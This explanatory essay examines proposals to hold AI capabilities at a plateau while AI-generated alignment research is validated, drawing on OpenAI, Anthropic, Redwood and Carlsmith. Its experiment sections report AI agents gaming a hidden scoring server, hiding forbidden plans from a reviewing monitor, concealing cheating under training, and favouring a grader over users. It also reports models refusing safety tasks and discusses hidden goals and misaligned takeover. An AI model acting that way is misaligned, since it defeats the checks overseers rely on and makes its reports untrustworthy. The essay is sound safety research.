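# Holding AI capabilities at a plateau while AI-generated alignment work is checked

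## What it means to hold AI capabilities at a plateau

A plateau is a deliberate hold on the capability of the strongest AI systems while other work, including safety research, continues. Supporters propose it because AI systems can now produce safety research faster than people can check it. If the systems keep getting stronger in the meantime, developers could end up relying on safety results that nobody has confirmed when they build very powerful AI. Supporters would stop raising capability at about the level of human researchers, use AI systems of that level for safety research, and raise capability again only when the checking has caught up.

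Capability means which tasks a system can complete, how well it does them, and how much of the work it can do without help. Alignment concerns whether the system does what the people who build and use it intend. A system can write excellent software and still cheat on its users' tests, and greater capability makes such a fault harder to catch and more harmful.

The usual way of aligning a model depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training then favours the kinds of answers they rated highly. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) starts from a weakness of this method, warning that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are. Such a system is called a superintelligence. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, describes it as a hypothetical AI smarter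 than all humans combined. He places it beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as a single system as smart as any person.

Most plateau proposals would stop at human-level research ability, which means doing research about as well as skilled human researchers. But some authors mean a system as good as a competent colleague, and others mean one that beats the best experts in nearly every field, so two people who both want to "stop at human level" may want to stop at quite different times.

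### Results that are quick to check and results that are not

Validation means establishing that a research result is true and works where people will use it. Reliance means acting on the result, for example by training a stronger model because the result indicates that doing so is safe. An unvalidated result does harm only when somebody relies on it. The temptation to do so grows with the backlog, which is the stock of alignment results that AI systems have produced and nobody has yet validated.

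Suppose an AI system rewrites part of a company's training software and reports that the new version needs 10% less computing time. An engineer can run both versions on the same data, time them, and test the resulting models. This takes days at most. If the report was wrong, the engineer restores the old version and the company loses very little.

Now suppose the same AI system proposes a training method and reports that it produces models with no hidden goals. A hidden goal, here, is a stable tendency, not revealed by ordinary testing, to steer towards an outcome the developers did not intend. Staff put a model through ten thousand test situations and it behaves well in all of them. That record is consistent with a model that has no hidden goal, but also with one that behaves badly only when there are signs that nobody is testing it. Staff could not distinguish the two by running ten thousand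 more tests of the same sort. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a 2023 footnote, writing that its approach assumed that models could not detect supervision during training and undermine it, and that this assumption might break down.

One partial check is to train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether detection methods find it. Success shows that the methods catch the kind of goal researchers know how to plant. They might still miss a goal that arose by accident in a more capable model, and researchers might not find out until the model was in a position to do damage.

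In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an essay on its alignment blog whose author thinks researchers are unlikely to understand misalignment well enough in the short term to predict reliably whether a particular attempt to align a model will succeed. The author is still fairly optimistic that existing techniques can adequately align early AGI systems, at least under ideal conditions. A person can therefore expect alignment to work and still doubt that anyone could show in advance that it would. The case for a plateau rests largely on that doubt.

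Some alignment research is much easier to check than the hidden-goals claim. When an experiment has a measurable outcome or a formal proof can settle the question, AI systems can get feedback almost as quickly as they do in coding. The backlog is worst for conceptual work, such as arguments about how systems that do not yet exist would behave.

Automation of AI research in general had advanced considerably by late 2026. In September OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured uneven progress. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks but failed three quarters of one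 class of complex coding tasks.

### Four policies that share a vocabulary

People who talk about "slowing down" or "pausing" AI may have any of four policies in mind. It helps to run them all on a single case. Imagine a company whose AI systems have produced 500 alignment results, of which its staff have validated 50. Here is what each policy, taken alone, would let the company do:

| Policy | Train stronger models? | Release new models? | Act on the other 450 results? |
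|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling reliance on alignment results | Yes | Yes | No, only as staff validate them |
| Slowing capability growth | Yes, but later or in smaller steps | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping at a chosen level (a plateau) | No, once models reach that level | Yes, up to that level | Yes, except to go above the level |
| Holding back release | Yes | No | Yes |

Throttling reliance on the 450 results is cautious, but the rule covers only the use of alignment results. The company can keep buying chips and improving its training software, because the results behind those steps are quick to check.

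Slowing capability growth delays the next, stronger model and gives its developer more time to prepare for it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports a small example from 30 November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was delaying its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

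During a plateau, AI models stop becoming more capable, but the company can keep running existing ones on safety research and everything else, in as many copies as its chips allow. Some versions also permit narrow training that makes a model better at safety work, provided its general abilities stay the same. Advocates stress how much would still change. Rodriguez and Cox summarised a July 2026 interview about one such proposal for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. They relay the claim that even AI frozen at today's level would transform society over 20 years on the scale of the internet. A plateau also needs a condition for ending it. In the proposal discussed in the interview, the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

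Holding back a model's release limits who can use it but does not stop its development. A company can still use an unreleased model internally for AI research. Readers of *AI pause* (2026), by AI safety researcher Katja Grace, argued over this point. One called a pause on public deployment without a pause on development "in many ways worse than useless". Another thought it roughly neutral, because it slightly weakens the commercial incentive to build stronger models but greatly reduces outside scrutiny of them.

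### From an automated researcher to a deliberate stop

OpenAI described an early version of the underlying idea in July 2023. Its new Superalignment team, led by cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

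The plan had three technical parts. The team needed a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, partly by having other AI systems help with the evaluation. It would search automatically for problematic behaviour in the resulting model and for problematic structures inside it. And it would train misaligned models on purpose, to confirm that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. These parts all bear on whether to trust the automated researcher. On how to check the large amount of research it would produce, OpenAI said only, in a footnote, that a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI treated human level as a stage on the way to superintelligence, and nothing in the announcement committed the company to wait there.

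The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Kahn, a half-dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. One of them said OpenAI never explained how to count the 20%, which could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, or one or two per cent for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment. But Leike said publicly that his team had struggled for computing power, and the one source who disputed part of the others' account disagreed only about when the trouble began. The team did produce some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker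 model to control a stronger one.

OpenAI gave a milder account. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research. Its president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, but this assurance did not cover how fast OpenAI would train stronger models.

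Later plans added a stop to capabilities growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted the options by the political will they require and the time they buy for safety work. With strong international cooperation (Plan A), the world might get ten years. If only the US government acts (Plan B), it might secure one to three years. In Plan C, a single responsible company is two to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses those months for safety work instead of staying ahead. In Plan D, even the company's leadership has little interest in safety, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power.

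*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 summary of rough research notes on Plan C, describes the steps in more detail. The leading company keeps raising capability until its systems could, with some further work, just about automate both AI research and technical safety research, and then it pauses. It uses most of its remaining lead to make those systems trustworthy and good at safety work, then hands them the job of developing their successors. It keeps part of the lead in reserve so that the systems don't have to rush.

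A company with only a few months to spend gets more safety research out of them if its AI systems are stronger, which argues for pausing late. According to the roadmap, pausing even later than this point would gain little, because human understanding would by then limit progress, and people would have to hold smarter systems back until they understood the research well enough to know it was correct. The reasoning also needs a premise, supplied by the summary, that the danger on the way up to the pause is fairly low compared with the danger beyond it. If methods for controlling untrustworthy AI looked likely to fail sooner, the company might have to pause sooner. The roadmap says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, since a lead of a few months allows too little safety work.

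The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, looked to an international agreement for more time. In its *AI 2040*, the 2026 successor to its scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China pause together in the mid-2030s, with AI at what Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as the level of top human geniuses.

By then, leaders of the top AI companies had also taken up the idea of limits, in a looser form. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In November he proposed industry-wide limits on AI development with a shared metric (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the labs to agree on how much smarter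 than people AI may become. Their proposal would require safeguards before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

### The main positions

Grace would stop now, because halting AI development takes time and practice, and by the time everyone is confident of the danger it will be very late to begin. The AI Futures Project would stop at human level, where AI systems could do an enormous amount of safety research and people could, with care, still contain them. Altman would slow down without stopping. In a statement quoted by Landymore, he calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and wants limits that rise as confidence in the safety measures grows. Others would neither stop nor slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) collects their objections, the loudest of which is that superintelligence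 is nowhere near, so a slowdown would sacrifice a great deal to prevent a threat that is not real.

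## Why slowing only the use of alignment results widens the gap

To a company that wants to be careful without falling behind, throttling reliance is probably the most attractive of the four policies, because it leaves the training schedule alone. The objection is that this rule slows one side of the company's research and hardly touches the other:

1. Capability results mostly confirm themselves, and quickly. A training run, a benchmark (a standard test that yields a score) or a few weeks of use shows whether a change worked.
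2. Many alignment results do not. The most direct test would be to build the powerful system and see how it behaves, which is too dangerous to try.
3. A rule against acting on unvalidated results therefore holds back many alignment results and few capability results.
4. AI systems produce both kinds faster than people alone could. Under the rule, models keep gaining capability at close to full speed, while the safety knowledge that staff may act on grows only as fast as they can check it.

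If all four premises hold, the gap between capability and validated safety knowledge grows until something else slows capability. This conclusion depends mostly on the first two premises, and both have exceptions.

### Why alignment results are slow to confirm

Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients is very informative, but they may die if it fails. Testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may reveal little about its effect on patients. Capability research has plenty of options between those extremes. Even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good, is eventually answered, because good ideas raise benchmark scores. For alignment, the direct experiment would be to release a misaligned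 superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. A safe substitute, such as rewarding AI systems for research that human evaluators like, may produce research that merely appeals to them. Griffin leaves open whether any alignment tasks have feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct, and considers this central to whether automated alignment research can keep up with capabilities.

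Researchers in other fields also make mistakes that take years to find. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually dislodged the idea. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* to explain why alignment can't count on such slow correction. The physicists' error did little harm while it lasted, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone noticed the mistake.

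They also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Their example is an AI researcher that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and reveals the test to the model by naming the file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher is unlikely to do.

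Papers that are individually sound can still mislead when taken together. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. These figures are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe the same situation. AI systems with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, so someone has to check how the results fit together as well as whether each one is right. This argument is conceptual, and experiments on checking would be needed to show how often reviewers miss such errors.

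### Which alignment research people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how it can be evaluated. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

Some alignment research can be checked by experiment. Researchers have trained models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. They have also planted hidden goals in models to test detection methods. People still have to interpret the results, but an interpretation usually leads to predictions that further experiments can test. Carlsmith thinks this work is about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, and in some ways easier, since researchers can look inside the models and run experiments at computer speed.

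Formal proof is another strong check, because people have a good record of judging whether mathematics is correct, even without software to verify it. Carlsmith considers it, like experiment, a reliable way to settle questions, though less central to alignment. A proof covers only the statement proved, which may not capture what people mean by a safe system.

The rest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes theories of what agency is, accounts of how future systems might go wrong, and overall strategies. Einstein's theory of relativity, though a huge conceptual advance, isn't conceptual research in this sense, because others could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Carlsmith is pessimistic about people's ability to judge conceptual research, citing the persistent disagreements in philosophy, politics and forecasting.

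The divide between quick and slow checking does not exactly match the divide between capability and alignment research. Some capability research involves fuzzy questions, and some alignment research has a measurable target, such as reducing how often a model cheats on its tests. Throttling would burden a company whose alignment work was nearly all experimental much less than one that depended on new theory. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that experimental work will be most of what it takes to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at the level of top human experts. He assumes that getting from there to safe superintelligence will require a good deal of conceptual work.

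Even at the earlier stage, someone has to combine the experiments into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Carlsmith counts this work as partly conceptual, so a company could validate every experiment promptly and still get stuck on the safety case it needs before it can rely on them.

### A worked illustration of the backlog

Suppose a company's AI systems produce 100 capability results and 100 alignment results every month. The company can use 90 of the capability results immediately. Checkers clear 20 alignment results a month, and the company follows a strict rule against using the rest.

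| After | Usable capability results | Validated alignment results | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 | 20 | 80 |
| 6 months | 540 | 120 | 480 |
| 12 months | 1,080 | 240 | 960 |

The gap between usable capability results and validated alignment results has grown by 70 a month, to 840, even though nobody has broken the rule or acted on a faulty safety result.

Suppose the company now holds its models' capability at its current level. The time needed to clear the backlog depends on the checking rate and on whether the AI systems keep producing alignment research. If they stop, it is the backlog divided by the checking rate. If they continue, it is the backlog divided by the checking rate minus the production rate, and the backlog never clears if checking is no faster than production.

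| Results checked per month | Alignment production stops | Alignment production continues at 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 months | Never clears, and grows by 80 a month |
| 100 | 9.6 months | Never clears, and stays at 960 |
| 180 | 5.3 months | 12 months |

A capability plateau therefore does nothing by itself to clear the backlog. It does prevent one kind of setback, in which a new model invalidates old checks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of research that assumes a model cannot interfere with its own training. If the next model can, every paper that relied on the assumption fails at once. If one new generation invalidated a quarter of the 240 validated results, 60 would go back in the queue and take the checkers three months to recheck.

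Slowing the use of alignment results does not in itself speed up checking. A company that has stopped training stronger models can move the freed staff and chips to checking, but only if its managers choose to. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental side of alignment first and using it to improve the tools for evaluating the rest. AI researchers could, for instance, insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people catch more of them.

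The illustration probably overstates the backlog, for two reasons. First, a company doesn't have to validate all 960 results, only those that bear on the decision in front of it. It could ask an AI system to pick the important ones, although, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, people would then be trusting the system's choice of evidence instead of the evidence itself. Second, the company could judge results by where they came from. Carlsmith compares reading a string theory textbook closely with looking into its authors' reputations and the peer review. If experiments showed that an AI researcher was reliable on a whole class of tasks, staff could accept hundreds of its results at once instead of checking each one. But this would leave the company badly exposed if the AI had behaved well only on the tasks it expected people to check.

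Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, roughly estimates that ten thousand AI researchers, each generating about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, would produce around a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day, some 10,000 times less. This ratio overstates the checking problem, because much of the AI output would be intermediate work that nobody needs to read. But reviewers who read only the conclusions would depend on other AI systems to summarise the rest accurately, and alignment research has not yet produced AI overseers reliable enough to do that.

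Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that even if a stronger AI did the checking, human understanding would be the limit. Much the same argument appears in the Plan C roadmap. By Redwood Research's rough estimate, people need at least a few months to work out how to hand over safety work safely, so a system that then worked 500 times faster than people instead of 20 times faster would save little time. Redwood Research also worries that developers are biased towards raising capability and might use safety as an excuse. It accepts that a stronger system could be worth having if people could safely get much more safety work out of it before the handover.

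### Capability gains that turn out not to be real

Capability results are not always self-confirming. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects, was for a time the standard measure of how well models write code. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why the company no longer reported scores on it. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, which meant that it had seen them in training. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen. The benchmark could also understate a model's ability. In an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, 59.4% had serious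 faults in their tests or descriptions, and many of the tests rejected correct answers.

SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, also had problems. The coding-tool company Cursor compared scores under the standard set-up with scores under a stricter one. The difference was under one point for Claude Opus 4.6, but 14.1 points for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 Max and 20.7 for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. The last figure is fairly persuasive because a company has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product. OpenAI's models generally showed smaller gaps. The US government's AI evaluation centre, CAISI, made a simpler mistake. Somebody had accidentally left the solution to one puzzle in a configuration file, and agents taking a hacking test found it.

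Shortcuts can inflate an agent's score by a very large amount. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores agents get by using a shortcut with the scores they get by solving the same task as intended. The shortcut scores were higher by 0.45 to 1.00. Such comparisons are possible only where a shortcut exists, so they show how large the inflation can be but are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs.

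If only 45 of the 90 apparently usable capability results in the illustration are real, the gap grows by 25 a month instead of 70. It stops growing only when real gains fall to 20 a month, the rate at which checkers clear alignment results. A company that couldn't tell real gains from false ones would also waste time building on the false ones, which would slow it further.

The more important difference is that capability mistakes are easier to recover from. Developers used SWE-bench Verified for a year and a half before OpenAI disowned it, but the harm was limited to some misleading announcements and perhaps some misdirected work. Customers would have noticed anyway if a model couldn't write software. Carlsmith makes the same comparison with cheating in automated research. If cheating spoils a training run, the company can try again, but if it spoils a safety case for a dangerous system,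 there may be no second attempt. Premise 1 is therefore safer if it is only that capability errors do tolerable harm before they are found, not that they are found within days.

### Making the next model wait for validated safety results

The illustration also assumed that the company could train a stronger model without validating any safety results. Suppose instead that it may not start the next training run until its checkers have validated a specified set of 60 results. At 20 a month, it can train at most one new model every three months, however many capability improvements accumulate. The limit on alignment results then also limits capability, which removes the asymmetry.

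This is a good reply, and it narrows the argument considerably. Slowing the use of alignment results widens the gap when there is no gate of this kind. The rule "we only act on validated safety research" does not include such a gate, though it can sound as if it does. A company that trains a stronger model without making any claim about safety has kept to the rule, because it has relied on no safety research.

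In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith prefers a series of gates to a single long pause. Developers would have to meet a standard before each new stage, without assuming that anyone had solved alignment for good. He also wants the rules to include a realistic way to meet the standard, and thinks the standard might reasonably change if unapproved projects were catching up. That flexibility is sensible, but it makes the gate weakest when competition is strongest, and the gap could then widen again. Redwood Research would ideally also require something like safety cases before capabilities advance further, but considers this unlikely to happen.

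A plateau that ends when a condition is met is a gate at one level of capability. Putting a gate at every step keeps safety work from ever falling far behind, but it also puts the checkers under constant pressure, since each batch they approve lets the company train its next model. The quickest way to go from 20 approvals a month to 100 is to check less carefully, and Bowkis and colleagues already expect the volume of AI-generated research to push reviewers that way. A plateau concentrates the same pressure when developers seek to end it. In either case, much depends on who writes the safety-case rules and who decides whether a developer has met them.

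### Alignment research that also improves capability

Holding back alignment research can slow capability even without a gate, because the two overlap. A model that cheats on coding tests is both a safety concern and a bad programmer. Carlsmith points out that ways of supervising hard-to-judge work are as valuable for building better products as for alignment, so companies have strong commercial reasons to develop them. Cheating and flattery also make AI systems less useful for capability research. On this view, companies will solve some of the checking problem anyway, because they can't automate much of the economy otherwise.

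This only partly reassures him. Companies might automate AI research before fields such as biology, in which case techniques for judging difficult work would arrive after much of the danger. The overlap also mostly concerns getting a model to do its assigned task well, which is the easiest part of alignment to check.

A single result can also be confirmed as useful before it is confirmed as safe. For example, a training method might halve detected cheating on coding tests. Engineers can see within days that the model is more useful, and they will want to adopt the method. It is harder to tell whether the method reduced the model's tendency to cheat or taught it to cheat less visibly. This worry has some experimental support. Carlsmith cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that training a model against bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its cheating without removing it. A rule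 that covers only "alignment results" might let the company adopt the method as a capability improvement, and staff could easily come to treat the model as safer too. To avoid this, the rule would have to apply to the safety claim, however the research was labeled.

Plentiful AI labour might even favour alignment over capability research. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, and Redwood Research expects that extra thinking, relative to extra chips, helps more with making AI systems safe to defer to than with capability research. If so, the illustration's assumption of equal output favours capability too much. But higher output helps only where checking keeps pace. If alignment production doubled to 200 results a month and checkers still cleared 20, the company would have no more validated results, and its backlog would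 grow by 180 a month instead of 80. Checking might well keep pace for work that AI systems can check by running an experiment, but there is less reason to expect this for conceptual work.

### Too little time to learn from handing work to AI

Letting capability run ahead also makes it harder to learn how far to trust AI systems, and better checking of individual results would not solve this. People learn how far to trust an AI system, like a colleague, partly by giving it responsibility and seeing how things turn out. A laboratory that lets AI systems decide which safety experiments to run would want to see how those decisions worked out before letting them decide more.

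Fast progress leaves less time to check AI systems' alignment work. Suppose it takes six months to find out whether an AI system's research priorities were wise, and a new generation of models arrives every two months. The evidence would then be about a system three generations old. If AI went from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it in less than a year, people might have only a few months with systems good enough to take over safety work before they had to decide whether to let them. Lermen similarly argues that self-amplifying research could leave very little time to study one generation, draw lessons and apply them to the next. Carlsmith puts great hope in automated alignment research, but he still thinks extra time is extremely valuable, because rushing the work in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

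Some opponents of a pause draw the opposite conclusion from nearly the same premise. They argue that safety research depends on a back-and-forth between new technology and its use in the world, which a pause would interrupt. This is a reasonable objection to stopping all AI work, but it applies less to a plateau, during which people can give existing models gradually more responsibility and see what happens. It still applies in part, because a plateau by design provides no experience with systems well beyond human level, and experience with human-level systems may be a poor guide to them.

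## Experiments on checking AI-generated alignment research

Researchers have begun to measure how good AI-generated alignment research is and how often checks catch its mistakes. Most of these experiments use problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could count the mistakes. They therefore mainly cover the experimental side of Carlsmith's division, where checking is easiest. Their error rates are probably lower than a company could expect on harder questions.

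### AI researchers scored on a hidden test

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on an alignment problem largely by themselves. The problem was how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The strong model had to learn from the weak model's unreliable labels which of two chat replies people prefer.

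The score, called performance gap recovered, is 0 if the student matches the weak teacher's accuracy and 1 if it matches the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student trained by the teacher that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, or 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods.

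The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On a set of maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often the correct one.
- On a set of coding problems, they ran the candidate programs to see which worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. They also grouped the programs by which AI model had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.
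- They read hidden labels off the scoring server by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose.
- They trained with many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run), kept the luckiest result and built the next attempt on it.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, such as ten across hundreds of hours. On the maths and coding problems, some of the tricks worked even on test data that the researchers had deliberately made different from the training data, so a standard check for overfitting would not have caught them.

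The real methods had mixed success elsewhere. Wen and colleagues applied two that the agents had developed on chat data to maths and coding. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there than in maths. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, within the range of chance. They suspect that they drew out the model's initial preferences poorly and that a better attempt might succeed.

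A larger study followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods for a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

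Chen and colleagues evidently took precautions because of the earlier cheating. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were trying to improve on, but they never saw the test questions, and nobody told them about a further benchmark. A monitoring model read their code before it ran. Each agent had to write up its method before seeing any result, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

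For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated tool that audits a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The gains held when the team used the same methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for one benchmark instead of several, their methods did not generalise.

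For a human comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. They covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence that agents can search through many ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour, than that they have better ideas.

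Starting the agents from a human idea did not help either. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), by contrast, found that people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas, but its task was to create a benchmark, whereas in Anthropic's study people had already chosen and tested the benchmarks. Together, the results suggest that people now contribute most by deciding what to measure. An agent can improve a score for days, but somebody still has to establish that the score measures what it appears to measure.

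Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it used training data made to resemble the benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model (some attempts fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The count is a minimum because it includes only what the monitoring caught. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also confirmed the cases, so it could share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

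Deliberate sabotage would be a more serious problem than score-chasing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused the tasks. Refusals are visible, but they could still skew a programme of automated research if the models kept declining the same kinds of experiment.

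### How many errors reviewers catch

A hidden test can score a training method, but most research also makes written claims that someone has to read and check. To measure how well reviewers do this, researchers insert known errors into sound papers and count how many the reviewers find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) applied this method to AI reviewers. The best system found 81.1% of 180 errors in machine-learning papers. In astrophysics papers, the best system found 70.6% of 177 errors, and one specialised reviewing agent found only 40.7%. Subtle errors were generally harder to find than blatant ones.

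Several AI reviewers together catch more errors than one, because they miss different things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This weakness matters for safety research, where a report might leave out the runs in which a model misbehaved. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the results don't show how much time a human checker would spend on errors that weren't there. It is also unknown how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers.

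Reviewers do much better when they can see how the work was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden faults in the methods of AI-produced research. Audits that used only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time. Audits that also used records of the workflow were right 81.5% of the time. A company that wants to validate AI research during a plateau would therefore have to keep the logs and code and set aside time to examine them. If its checkers read only the finished papers, they would clear the backlog faster, but their approval would be weak evidence that the methods were sound.

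The manuscripts need checking. According to the same source, Beel and colleagues found in 2025 that five of twelve automated experiments failed in execution and that four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. AI systems have improved since then, but AI reviewers still have trouble finding the kind of error that matters most here, which is cheating on the objective. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes a test, HackBench, in which research agents must locate the cheating in a piece of work, and current agents could not do this well enough.

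### Teaching o3 what its grader wanted

Someone who examines the logs can see when an agent's cheating has distorted its test results. It is harder to tell whether a well-behaved agent is pursuing the researchers' goal or just a high score, because both lead to the same behaviour as long as the score rewards what the researchers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. An automated grader scored the model's work and rewarded good answers.

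The researchers wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained the saved versions on them. In one set, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy of each model on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model's code followed the grader's preference in both cases, the model was more sensitive to what the grader rewarded than to what users wanted. They repeated the experiment with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with a fictional European law as a control.

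The experiment put the grader's preferences in conflict with the user's because earlier attempts had been ambiguous. A model that has learned only that the grader likes a certain style may adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. The experiment supplied the information about the grader through training instead of the prompt because a capable model might recognise a prompt about graders as a test. In one selected transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised such a prompt as a test and wrote the code the user wanted.

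Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed much less over the training run. This makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later versions were better at absorbing documents. The researchers tested several other explanations, but none accounted for the trend.

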